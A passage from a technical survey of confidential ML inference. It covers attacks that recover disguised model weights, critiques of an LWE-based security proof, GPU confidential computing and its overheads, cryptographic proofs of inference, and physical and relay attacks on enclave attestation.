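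Once an attacker knows the line, they can easily ignore the mask. A column with 768 entries has 768 independent directions, and v affects only one of them. In the other 767, each disguised column is still a scaled copy of the original, so the attacker can again compare it with the public parent.

Liu and colleagues tested this attack, ArrowRevelio, on six combinations of model and task: three classifiers, a model that outlines growths in medical images, and two image generators. It matched 99.92 to 100% of the disguised columns to their public counterparts. The table compares the original models with the recovered copies.

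| Model and task | Original's score | Copy's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, images in 100 categories | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, sentiment of film reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, sentiment of film reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining growths | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The evidence from the copied image generators is weaker, because their pictures were recognisably similar but differed in detail. For BERT, the whole attack took 11.5 seconds on a workstation. Unlike ArrowMatch, it used no training data and never queried the protected model.

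A fainter mask would be harder to find, but it would also change the columns' directions less, restoring the weakness that ArrowMatch exploits. Larger models probably don't help either, because according to Liu and colleagues' analysis, the shared vector stands out more as the matrices get wider. However, they tested only models of moderate size.

The obvious fix is to use several shared vectors instead of one. The number of independent shared vectors is the mask's rank. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, where most weight columns have 768 entries. The last column of the table below shows how much arithmetic the enclave needs to remove the mask, as a share of what it would need to compute the protected layers itself.

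| Rank of the mask | Correspondences recovered | Copy's agreement with the original | Enclave's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has only two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. At that rank, however, the enclave gains nothing by using the GPU. The attacker still learns almost the entire secret order, because 256 directions remain unmasked, but fails to recover the weights within the masked directions. An attacker who also had some training data might partly make up for that.

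A mask of independent random numbers would leave no such pattern, but Zhou and colleagues explain why it is useless here. If the GPU holds W + R, the enclave has to compute xR and subtract it from the result, and computing xR takes as many multiplications as computing xW. The enclave cannot compute xR in advance because, unlike Slalom's correction term rW, it depends on the input.

A disguise therefore needs some regularity that lets the enclave remove it with little computation, and an attacker can look for the same regularity. Similarly, the regularity of the fixed basis that Saini and colleagues broke both saved computation and leaked information.

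### New secrets can give the attacker more to compare

Wang and colleagues suggest changing ArrowCloak's secrets from time to time. This can help an attacker, because the underlying weights stay the same and the attacker can keep every disguised copy.

Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, compares such copies. The mask changes from one copy to the next while the weights do not, so the attack can match the columns across copies and separate the weights from the masks. Four matched copies are enough. The attack then uses the public parent and a little training data to recover the remaining order and scales.

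It also covers more than one design. Zhou and colleagues consider four simple operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, changing a small share of the entries, and adding a low-rank mask. They prove that any sequence of these operations is equivalent to applying each of them once, so adding more rounds gives no new kind of protection.

One of the designs that Collapse broke is LoRO, which adds a low-rank mask to the weights. Xiong, Sun and colleagues proposed it in *LoRO* to fix weaknesses in earlier disguises. In their own tests, an attacker's copies were only 0.94 times as accurate as the reference, and LoRO took 1.49 times as long as unprotected inference, compared with 112 times for the enclave alone.

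Zhou and colleagues propose adding operations that mix columns with one another and change rows and columns together. Against this version, Collapse did no better on average than an attacker without the weights. But they did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, and ArrowCloak had passed the same sort of test. They say they do not claim general security.

### Why the link to Learning with Errors did not hold

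Wang and colleagues had also defended ArrowCloak mathematically, arguing that recovering the weights amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography.

In the learning with errors (LWE) problem, someone chooses secret numbers and publishes many equations about them modulo q, each with a small random error. Ordinary algebra would recover the secrets if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover them when the errors are present and the parameters have suitable sizes.

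ArrowCloak's weights satisfy an equation that looks similar:

public weights = disguised weights × secret matrix + change made by fine-tuning

The secret matrix undoes the disguise, and the change from fine-tuning serves as the random error. Liu and colleagues found three gaps in the argument.

The most basic problem with this argument is that it runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE, one has to show that a fast method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues showed only that an ArrowCloak problem can be written as an LWE problem, and a hard kind of problem can have easy cases. For example, factoring large numbers is hard in general, but a 1 followed by a thousand zeros is easy to factor.

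The arithmetic in the argument is also wrong. LWE needs whole numbers, so every matrix in the equation is multiplied by the same large factor and rounded. But the product of two scaled matrices contains the factor twice, while the other terms contain it once. With a factor of 256, the true equation 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 would become the false equation 128 × 128 = 64. Reducing modulo q does not fix this mismatch.

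LWE is believed to be hard when the published coefficients are uniformly random and the errors are independent of them, but in ArrowCloak the coefficients and errors both come from the same secret weights.

Wang and colleagues had checked only the errors, testing whether the changes made by fine-tuning followed a bell curve and were spread widely enough. The spread is weak evidence, because choosing a larger scaling factor increases it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the checks on their six models, every layer passed the spread test, but none of the 256 layers in the two image generators followed a bell curve. ArrowRevelio still recovered every correspondence in BERT, even though all 73 of its protected layers passed both tests.

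Chiang, Zingg and colleagues independently criticised ArrowCloak's proof in July 2026, in an appendix to their preprint on MOSAIC. According to Liu and colleagues, the appendix observes that replacing the change made by fine-tuning with fresh random noise gives results that look different from ArrowCloak's real ones. The change therefore cannot simply stand in for the random errors that LWE requires. This criticism undermines the proof but does not show how to recover any weights, which ArrowRevelio then demonstrated.

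### Are there disguises with proofs?

There are proofs that low-rank masks reveal little about a hidden matrix, but they assume the matrix is uniformly random, which real models' weights are not. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) studies masks in a finite field with q elements. Under that assumption, if the mask is built from r random columns and r random rows, seeing the masked matrix improves the server's chance of guessing any yes-or-no fact about the hidden one by at most q⁻ʳ/2. With arithmetic modulo 2 and r = 10, the server could guess a particular entry with a probability of less than 50.05%, even with unlimited computing power.

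This bound is consistent with the attacks on ArrowCloak and LoRO, because it assumes a uniformly random matrix, which has no public parent and no typical size for its entries. Cohen and colleagues extend the bound to other matrices, but it weakens quickly as the server's prior knowledge grows. If rounded weights take only 256 of the 17 million values in Slalom's field, the bound for a 768 by 768 matrix exceeds 100% at every rank, so it gives no guarantee. They also show that a server can identify the matrix if only one plausible candidate is close enough to what it observes.

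MOSAIC, the system that Chiang and colleagues propose, combines low-rank factors with additional noise, as Cohen and colleagues describe it. A low-rank product modulo q plus small random errors has the form of an LWE problem. For suitable sizes, the sum should therefore look uniformly random to anyone without the secret factors and hide a matrix whether or not the matrix has a public parent. The enclave can remove the low-rank part with little computation, but a small error stays in the result.

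Such a mask needs a much higher rank than ArrowCloak's, typically in the hundreds or more. At rank 1,000, removing it from the Llama layer would take 18.4 million multiplications, or 31% of the number needed for the full product. This share falls as layers get larger. In Merbaum and colleagues' setting, the trusted side is a GPU that sends work to three untrusted ones.

MOSAIC does not check the GPU's results, but Freivalds' check should work with it. The noise is part of the masked matrix, so an honest GPU could still return an exact product.

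Refael and colleagues also call SLIP provably secure, but their claim depends on the hypothesis that the exposed part of the weights is useless to a thief. Wang, Guan and colleagues, who designed SLIM, write that earlier schemes with guarantees are slow and that the fast ones are insecure.

### What if the model has no public parent?

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all compare the disguised weights with the public model that the secret one came from. An attacker who doesn't know which model that was can score each candidate by how clearly its columns match the disguised ones, as Liu and colleagues propose. For a protected GPT-2, the true parent scored 0.80, while an independently trained GPT-2 scored 0.009.

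The attack failed when it used the unrelated model as its reference. It recovered 0.09% of the correspondences, and the copy was right 51.8% of the time on a task with two possible answers. A model that shares only the parent's architecture therefore cannot replace the parent as the reference.

Wang and colleagues suggest that ArrowCloak, and perhaps even the simpler disguises, would protect a model trained from scratch. This is plausible, but they did not test it against an attack designed for such models, and parts of the known attacks would still work. ArrowRevelio finds the shared vector from the disguised weights alone. Collapse needs the public parent only for its last stage and can separate weights from masks without it. In both cases, the order and scales of the columns would remain secret.

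How well that protects the weights is an open question. A thief doesn't need the original order, because a network works equally well with its internal values rearranged, as long as neighbouring layers use the same arrangement. The disguised layers might reveal enough about one another for the thief to find such an arrangement.

### Keeping the private part in the enclave

A fine-tuned model can run without disguised weights. The GPU can hold the parent model's weights, which are already public, while the enclave keeps whatever the company has added.

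Splitting a model between the enclave and the GPU works only if the two parts are separate. Some early designs took a trained model, kept the layers that seemed important in the enclave, and left the others outside, undisguised. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) showed that the exposed layers revealed too much. The paper proposes TEESlice, in which the owner divides the model before training it on private data. The public weights stay unchanged, and the private training goes into small added parts that never leave the enclave. The aim is to leave a thief no better off than someone who can only query the model.

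Fine-tuning changes a model very little, which is why ArrowMatch works and also why the added parts can be small. A LoRA adapter, for example, stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, which Wang and colleagues used in some tests, the enclave would need about 295,000 multiplications per input to apply an adapter for the Llama layer, or 0.5% of those needed for the full product. When they instead merged such changes into the weights and disguised the result with the five older methods, ArrowMatch worked as well as before.

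The enclave still has to mask what it sends to the GPU. Otherwise, the host could solve for the weights of the private parts. Slalom's masks and checks suit this arrangement well because the weights W that the GPU holds are public.

TEESlice requires the owner to train the model in this divided form, so it does not protect an existing model without further training. It also needs a public model to start from. The owner of a model trained from scratch has no public part to give to the GPU, and must either disguise the weights or use hardware that can run the whole model securely.

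## Do protected GPUs or cryptographic proofs replace these methods?

GPUs with built-in protection largely replace these methods in data centres that have them. They can work on the weights and the user's data directly, without masks, checks or disguises, and a well-configured system loses only a few percent of its speed. Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust any hardware, but they are still far too slow for most uses and do not hide the input from the provider. Running the whole model in the processor's enclave is also practical if the model is small.

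| Method | Whom the user must trust | Guarantees against the host | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected GPU | Makers of the processor and the GPU | Integrity, input privacy, model confidentiality | 1–18% slower than an unprotected GPU, or worse if badly configured |
| Cryptographic proof | No hardware maker | Integrity | About 100 times slower than VeriAttn |
| Whole model in the enclave | Maker of the processor | Integrity, input privacy, model confidentiality | 8–20 times slower than an unprotected GPU |
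| Work split with an untrusted GPU | Maker of the processor | Integrity and input privacy, plus model confidentiality if the disguise holds | About 2–5 times faster than the enclave alone, in recent language-model tests that each covered one guarantee |

### How a protected GPU joins the enclave

Nvidia first built this protection, which it calls confidential computing, into its Hopper generation of GPUs, such as the H100. It has published few technical details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works from patents, driver code and experiments. The GPU cannot protect a workload by itself. It needs a protected virtual machine on the processor, such as TDX or SEV-SNP, and the two connect as follows:

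1. The GPU starts its internal security processors in sequence and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
2. Nvidia's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. The two sides derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 keys in all on an H100.
3. The GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region of its memory.
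4. The virtual machine requests an attestation report, which the GPU signs with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip. The virtual machine traces the key's certificates back to Nvidia and compares the report's firmware measurements with Nvidia's reference values.
5. If everything matches, the user or the management software marks the GPU as ready. NVIDIA's documentation warns that this does not happen automatically.

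In this process the virtual machine verifies the GPU, but someone also has to verify the virtual machine, because a genuine GPU is little help if the virtual machine controlling it is unprotected. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how a remote user checks both attestation reports together.

The virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU and places it in shared memory. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside the protected region. Each message uses a new counter value, so the host cannot replay an old one. The GPU also runs the non-linear steps, so data does not have to cross the link at every layer as it does in Slalom. Once the weights are loaded, little more than the prompt and the generated tokens has to cross.

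Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. A host could use this data to follow the commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The time a large transfer takes can also reveal its size. Gu and colleagues reported these problems to Nvidia, but could not determine whether the main path for computing work is secure, because its software is closed-source.

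### What the protection costs

Measured overheads vary widely. On a rented H100, Chrapek and colleagues found that protection reduced Llama2 7B's throughput by 4 to 8%, and the loss was smaller for large batches and long inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on Google Cloud. The first token arrived 22% later for Mistral-7B and 28% later for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and total throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper gives the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the protected speed instead of the unprotected speed.

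Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested Nvidia's newer B200. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four protected GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower because the GPUs exchange much more data, all of it encrypted.

Their measurements also suggest why other results are worse. Protection adds about 12 microseconds to every command the processor sends, but it does not slow the GPU's arithmetic. In a test program that sent 181 commands per token step, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection as without. When the program recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as a unit, the difference fell to 4%. With standard serving software, a single protected GPU lost 35 to 39% of its speed, but less than 1% with the same kind of fix. Wang, Waqas and Smith did not trace the cause of their losses, so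 better software might have reduced them.

Even the worst of these figures compares well with splitting the work. SpliTEE, which masks a language model's inputs but does not check the results, is still about seven times slower than an unprotected GPU, judging by its designers' measurements.

### Which GPUs have it?

In September 2025, Chrapek and colleagues wrote that Nvidia offered GPU protection only on H100 and B100 systems, not on cheaper and older GPUs such as the A100. They could rent a protected H100 only from Microsoft and Google. The Titan Xp used for Slalom, the GTX 1080 used for ArrowCloak and the A40 used for TwinShield all predate this protection.

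Protection also differs between GPU generations. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, so data passing between protected H100s must go through the CPU. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the B100 encrypts both.

### SAGE: protection by stopwatch

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) is an attempt to establish trust in an ordinary A100 using only software. An SGX enclave on the same machine sends the GPU a small program and a set of random challenges. The program computes a checksum of its own code that depends on the challenges, and the enclave checks both the answer and the time it took. The program is meant to run as fast as possible and occupy the whole GPU, so an attacker who altered it would either get the checksum wrong or need extra instructions, which would take more time.

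An honest run took 0.4941 seconds on average, only slightly under the cutoff of 0.4964 seconds. With one extra instruction in the program's main loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the cutoff. After a successful test, the enclave and the GPU agree on a key they can use to encrypt code and data. SAGE then added less than 5% to the running time of GPU tasks that took longer than about 14 milliseconds, not counting encryption.

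However, the timing test used a version of SAGE that did not modify its own code as it ran, and SAGE relies on self-modification to stop an attacker from running an altered copy elsewhere in memory. A version with self-modification that also kept the GPU fully busy took 12.4 seconds, and the Intel processor needed 39 minutes to compute the expected answer. The enclave could compute the answer in advance because it chooses the challenges, but Ivanov and colleagues consider this version impractical.

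A bigger limitation is that SAGE assumes the GPU's hardware and firmware are trustworthy and that the enclave knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed. It defends against remote attackers who have taken over the machine's software. In the cloud and on customers' devices, the adversary is usually the machine's owner, who could install a faster GPU or tap its connections. SAGE is better suited to an organisation that trusts its own hardware but worries about malware.

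### Proofs that need no enclave

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular output follows from a particular input and a committed set of weights. The provider expresses the model's computation as a very large system of equations, usually in a finite field, and produces a proof that they all hold. Anyone with the proof can check it without redoing the computation. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

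With a cryptographic proof, the user doesn't have to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia, and no leak from an enclave can make a false answer pass. But the provider still needs the input and the weights to run the model, so the proof hides neither from the host. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, could hide the input, but Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times. It also doesn't show that the server computed correctly.

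Producing a proof takes much more work than running the model. Chen and colleagues compared VeriAttn, their system for checking attention with an enclave, with zkLLM, a 2024 proof system for language models. On LLaMA3-8B, zkLLM took roughly 100 times as long as VeriAttn, both to process a prompt and to generate each token. But zkLLM gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes the chance of accepting any false result negligible, while VeriAttn tolerates small errors.

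VeriAttn was 2 to 5 times faster than TDX alone, so zkLLM is roughly 20 to 45 times slower than running the whole model in an enclave. A faster prover could narrow this gap, but it would have to be dozens of times faster than zkLLM to close it.

A user can also verify the GPU's results without trusting an enclave by running a Freivalds-style check on their own computer, as in CommitLLM and Maverick. These checks take milliseconds per token or per matrix product. Unlike a public proof, a check with a secret vector convinces only the person who holds the secret.

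### Putting the whole model in the enclave

Running everything in the enclave is the simplest design, and it gives all three guarantees without finite fields, stored masks or disguised weights. However, the processor is much slower than a GPU. In Dong and Wang's tests, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 26 tokens a second in TDX and 203 with an unprotected GPU, about 8 times as many. With 14 billion parameters, the speeds were 3.4 and 69 tokens a second, a difference of about 20 times.

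Better software can reduce this gap. Recent Intel server processors have instructions for matrix arithmetic, called AMX. On the same processor model that Dong and Wang used, Chrapek and colleagues found that an Intel library that uses AMX ran Llama2 7B about twice as fast as the standard Hugging Face software. In their tests on a single processor, every protected setup produced each token in well under 200 milliseconds, which is about the time a person takes to read a word.

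Overhead is higher for models that don't fit in the memory attached to one processor. Llama2 70B needed two processors, and TDX no longer met the 200-millisecond target. TDX's overhead rose to between 12 and 24%, and SGX's to as much as 230%. Data passing between the processors has to be encrypted, and neither TDX nor SGX placed data well across the two processors' memory.

For a small model with few users, the enclave can be the cheapest protected option. At Google Cloud's prices, generating text from Llama2 7B on a protected H100 cost up to twice as much as in TDX. The H100's cost disadvantage disappeared when it processed 128 requests at once, and it also compared better on long inputs. Intel provided hardware and some other support for the study.

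### What happens if the enclave leaks?

Three of the methods in the table depend on a processor enclave. The protected GPU is one of them, because the virtual machine that controls the GPU also handles its data and holds its keys.

Splitting the work adds a weakness because an attacker who can read the enclave's memory but not change it can still defeat both integrity and privacy. With the secret check vector, the attacker can make false answers pass, and with the masks, they can read the inputs. If the secret scales and order also leak, the attacker can recover the disguised weights too.

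If the whole model runs in the enclave, the same attacker learns the input and the weights but cannot change the computation. A split system could also keep its integrity by drawing a fresh random vector after receiving each answer, but Slalom's fast check requires choosing the vector in advance.

Researchers demonstrated such leaks on server hardware in 2025. In TEE.fail, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic, SecurityWeek reported. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The team used it to extract secret keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. Intel (2025) explains that when data has few possible values, an observer can build a dictionary linking encrypted values to their unencrypted contents.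 Earlier that autumn, the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks had targeted older Intel servers with DDR4 memory.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak from one enclave. Its holder can sign reports for an enclave that does not exist, so that users send their secrets to an ordinary program. TEE.fail also showed that stolen keys let an attacker run a GPU workload without the Nvidia protection that the user expects.

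Intel says physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no fix. A cloud customer therefore still has to trust the provider to guard its server rooms and stop its staff from opening the machines. That may be reasonable with a large provider, but less so with an unknown company renting out spare servers.

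The problem is worse for a company that puts its model on a customer's own server, because the adversary there has physical access to the machine. These three attacks targeted server memory, so they are not evidence that the same method works on phones with ARM TrustZone. But an enclave whose guarantees exclude physical attacks is a weak basis for protecting a model from the device's owner.

### Is the user talking to the right enclave?

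An attacker may not need to open the machine if they can divert the user's connection to a different one. On an ordinary secure connection, the server presents a certificate that shows whose server it is. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined two protocols that send attestation evidence in place of this certificate. The client then knows what software is running but not whose machine it is running on, which makes the diversion possible.

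In a relay attack, the client accepts evidence from one machine while exchanging data with another. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) formally analysed seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection while it is being set up, and found that none prevented the attack. The attack requires a private connection key from the genuine virtual machine, but no physical access to the server.

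The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025, and the trade press first covered it in July 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) named Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. The proposed fix is to attest after the connection is set up. One vendor, Privasys, made this change in September 2026. At that time, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered Meta's and Edgeless's systems vulnerable. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* proposes another fix, TLSLatch, which attests the key material of the current connection and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds.

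Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could exploit these flaws. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is dangerous only if the other machine is open to physical attack, since a sound enclave running the same program would still protect the data. It also assumes that the key needed for a relay attack can leak only through physical access. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point to other ways a key can be exposed, such as faulty random number generation, which can make keys predictable. Some AMD processors had such a flaw in 2025.

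Redirection matters most in the cloud, where every user sends private data to a distant machine. Inference on a customer's device needs no such connection, so the risk there arises when the company first sends the weights or their decryption key. The device's owner could then try to pass off another machine's evidence as the device's own.

### When is splitting the work still better?

Splitting the work between an enclave and a GPU has little benefit on a server with a modern protected GPU, but it remains useful for the many GPUs without built-in protection. Chen and colleagues designed VeriAttn partly for small local data centres, which have a mixture of GPUs and limited budgets. Splitting is worthwhile there when a model is too slow in the enclave alone and most of its work is in large matrix products, as with image classifiers such as VGG16. Language models benefit less, and no existing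 system combines fast checks with strong masks for attention.

Some users may trust the processor's maker but not the GPU's. To use a protected GPU, they must trust Nvidia's chips, firmware and driver, much of which outsiders cannot inspect. Freivalds' check and fresh masks don't require this trust, because their guarantees hold even if the GPU is malicious.

The two approaches can also work together, as in Maverick's private mode, where a trusted GPU replaces the enclave. An operator with only a few protected GPUs could make more use of its older ones this way.

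Phones and ordinary laptops do not have Nvidia's protected server GPUs, so splitting the work remains an option there too. Splitting suits fine-tuned public models best, because the company's private additions can stay in the enclave. But the gain may be small if the device's GPU is as slow as the one in ShadowNet's tests.
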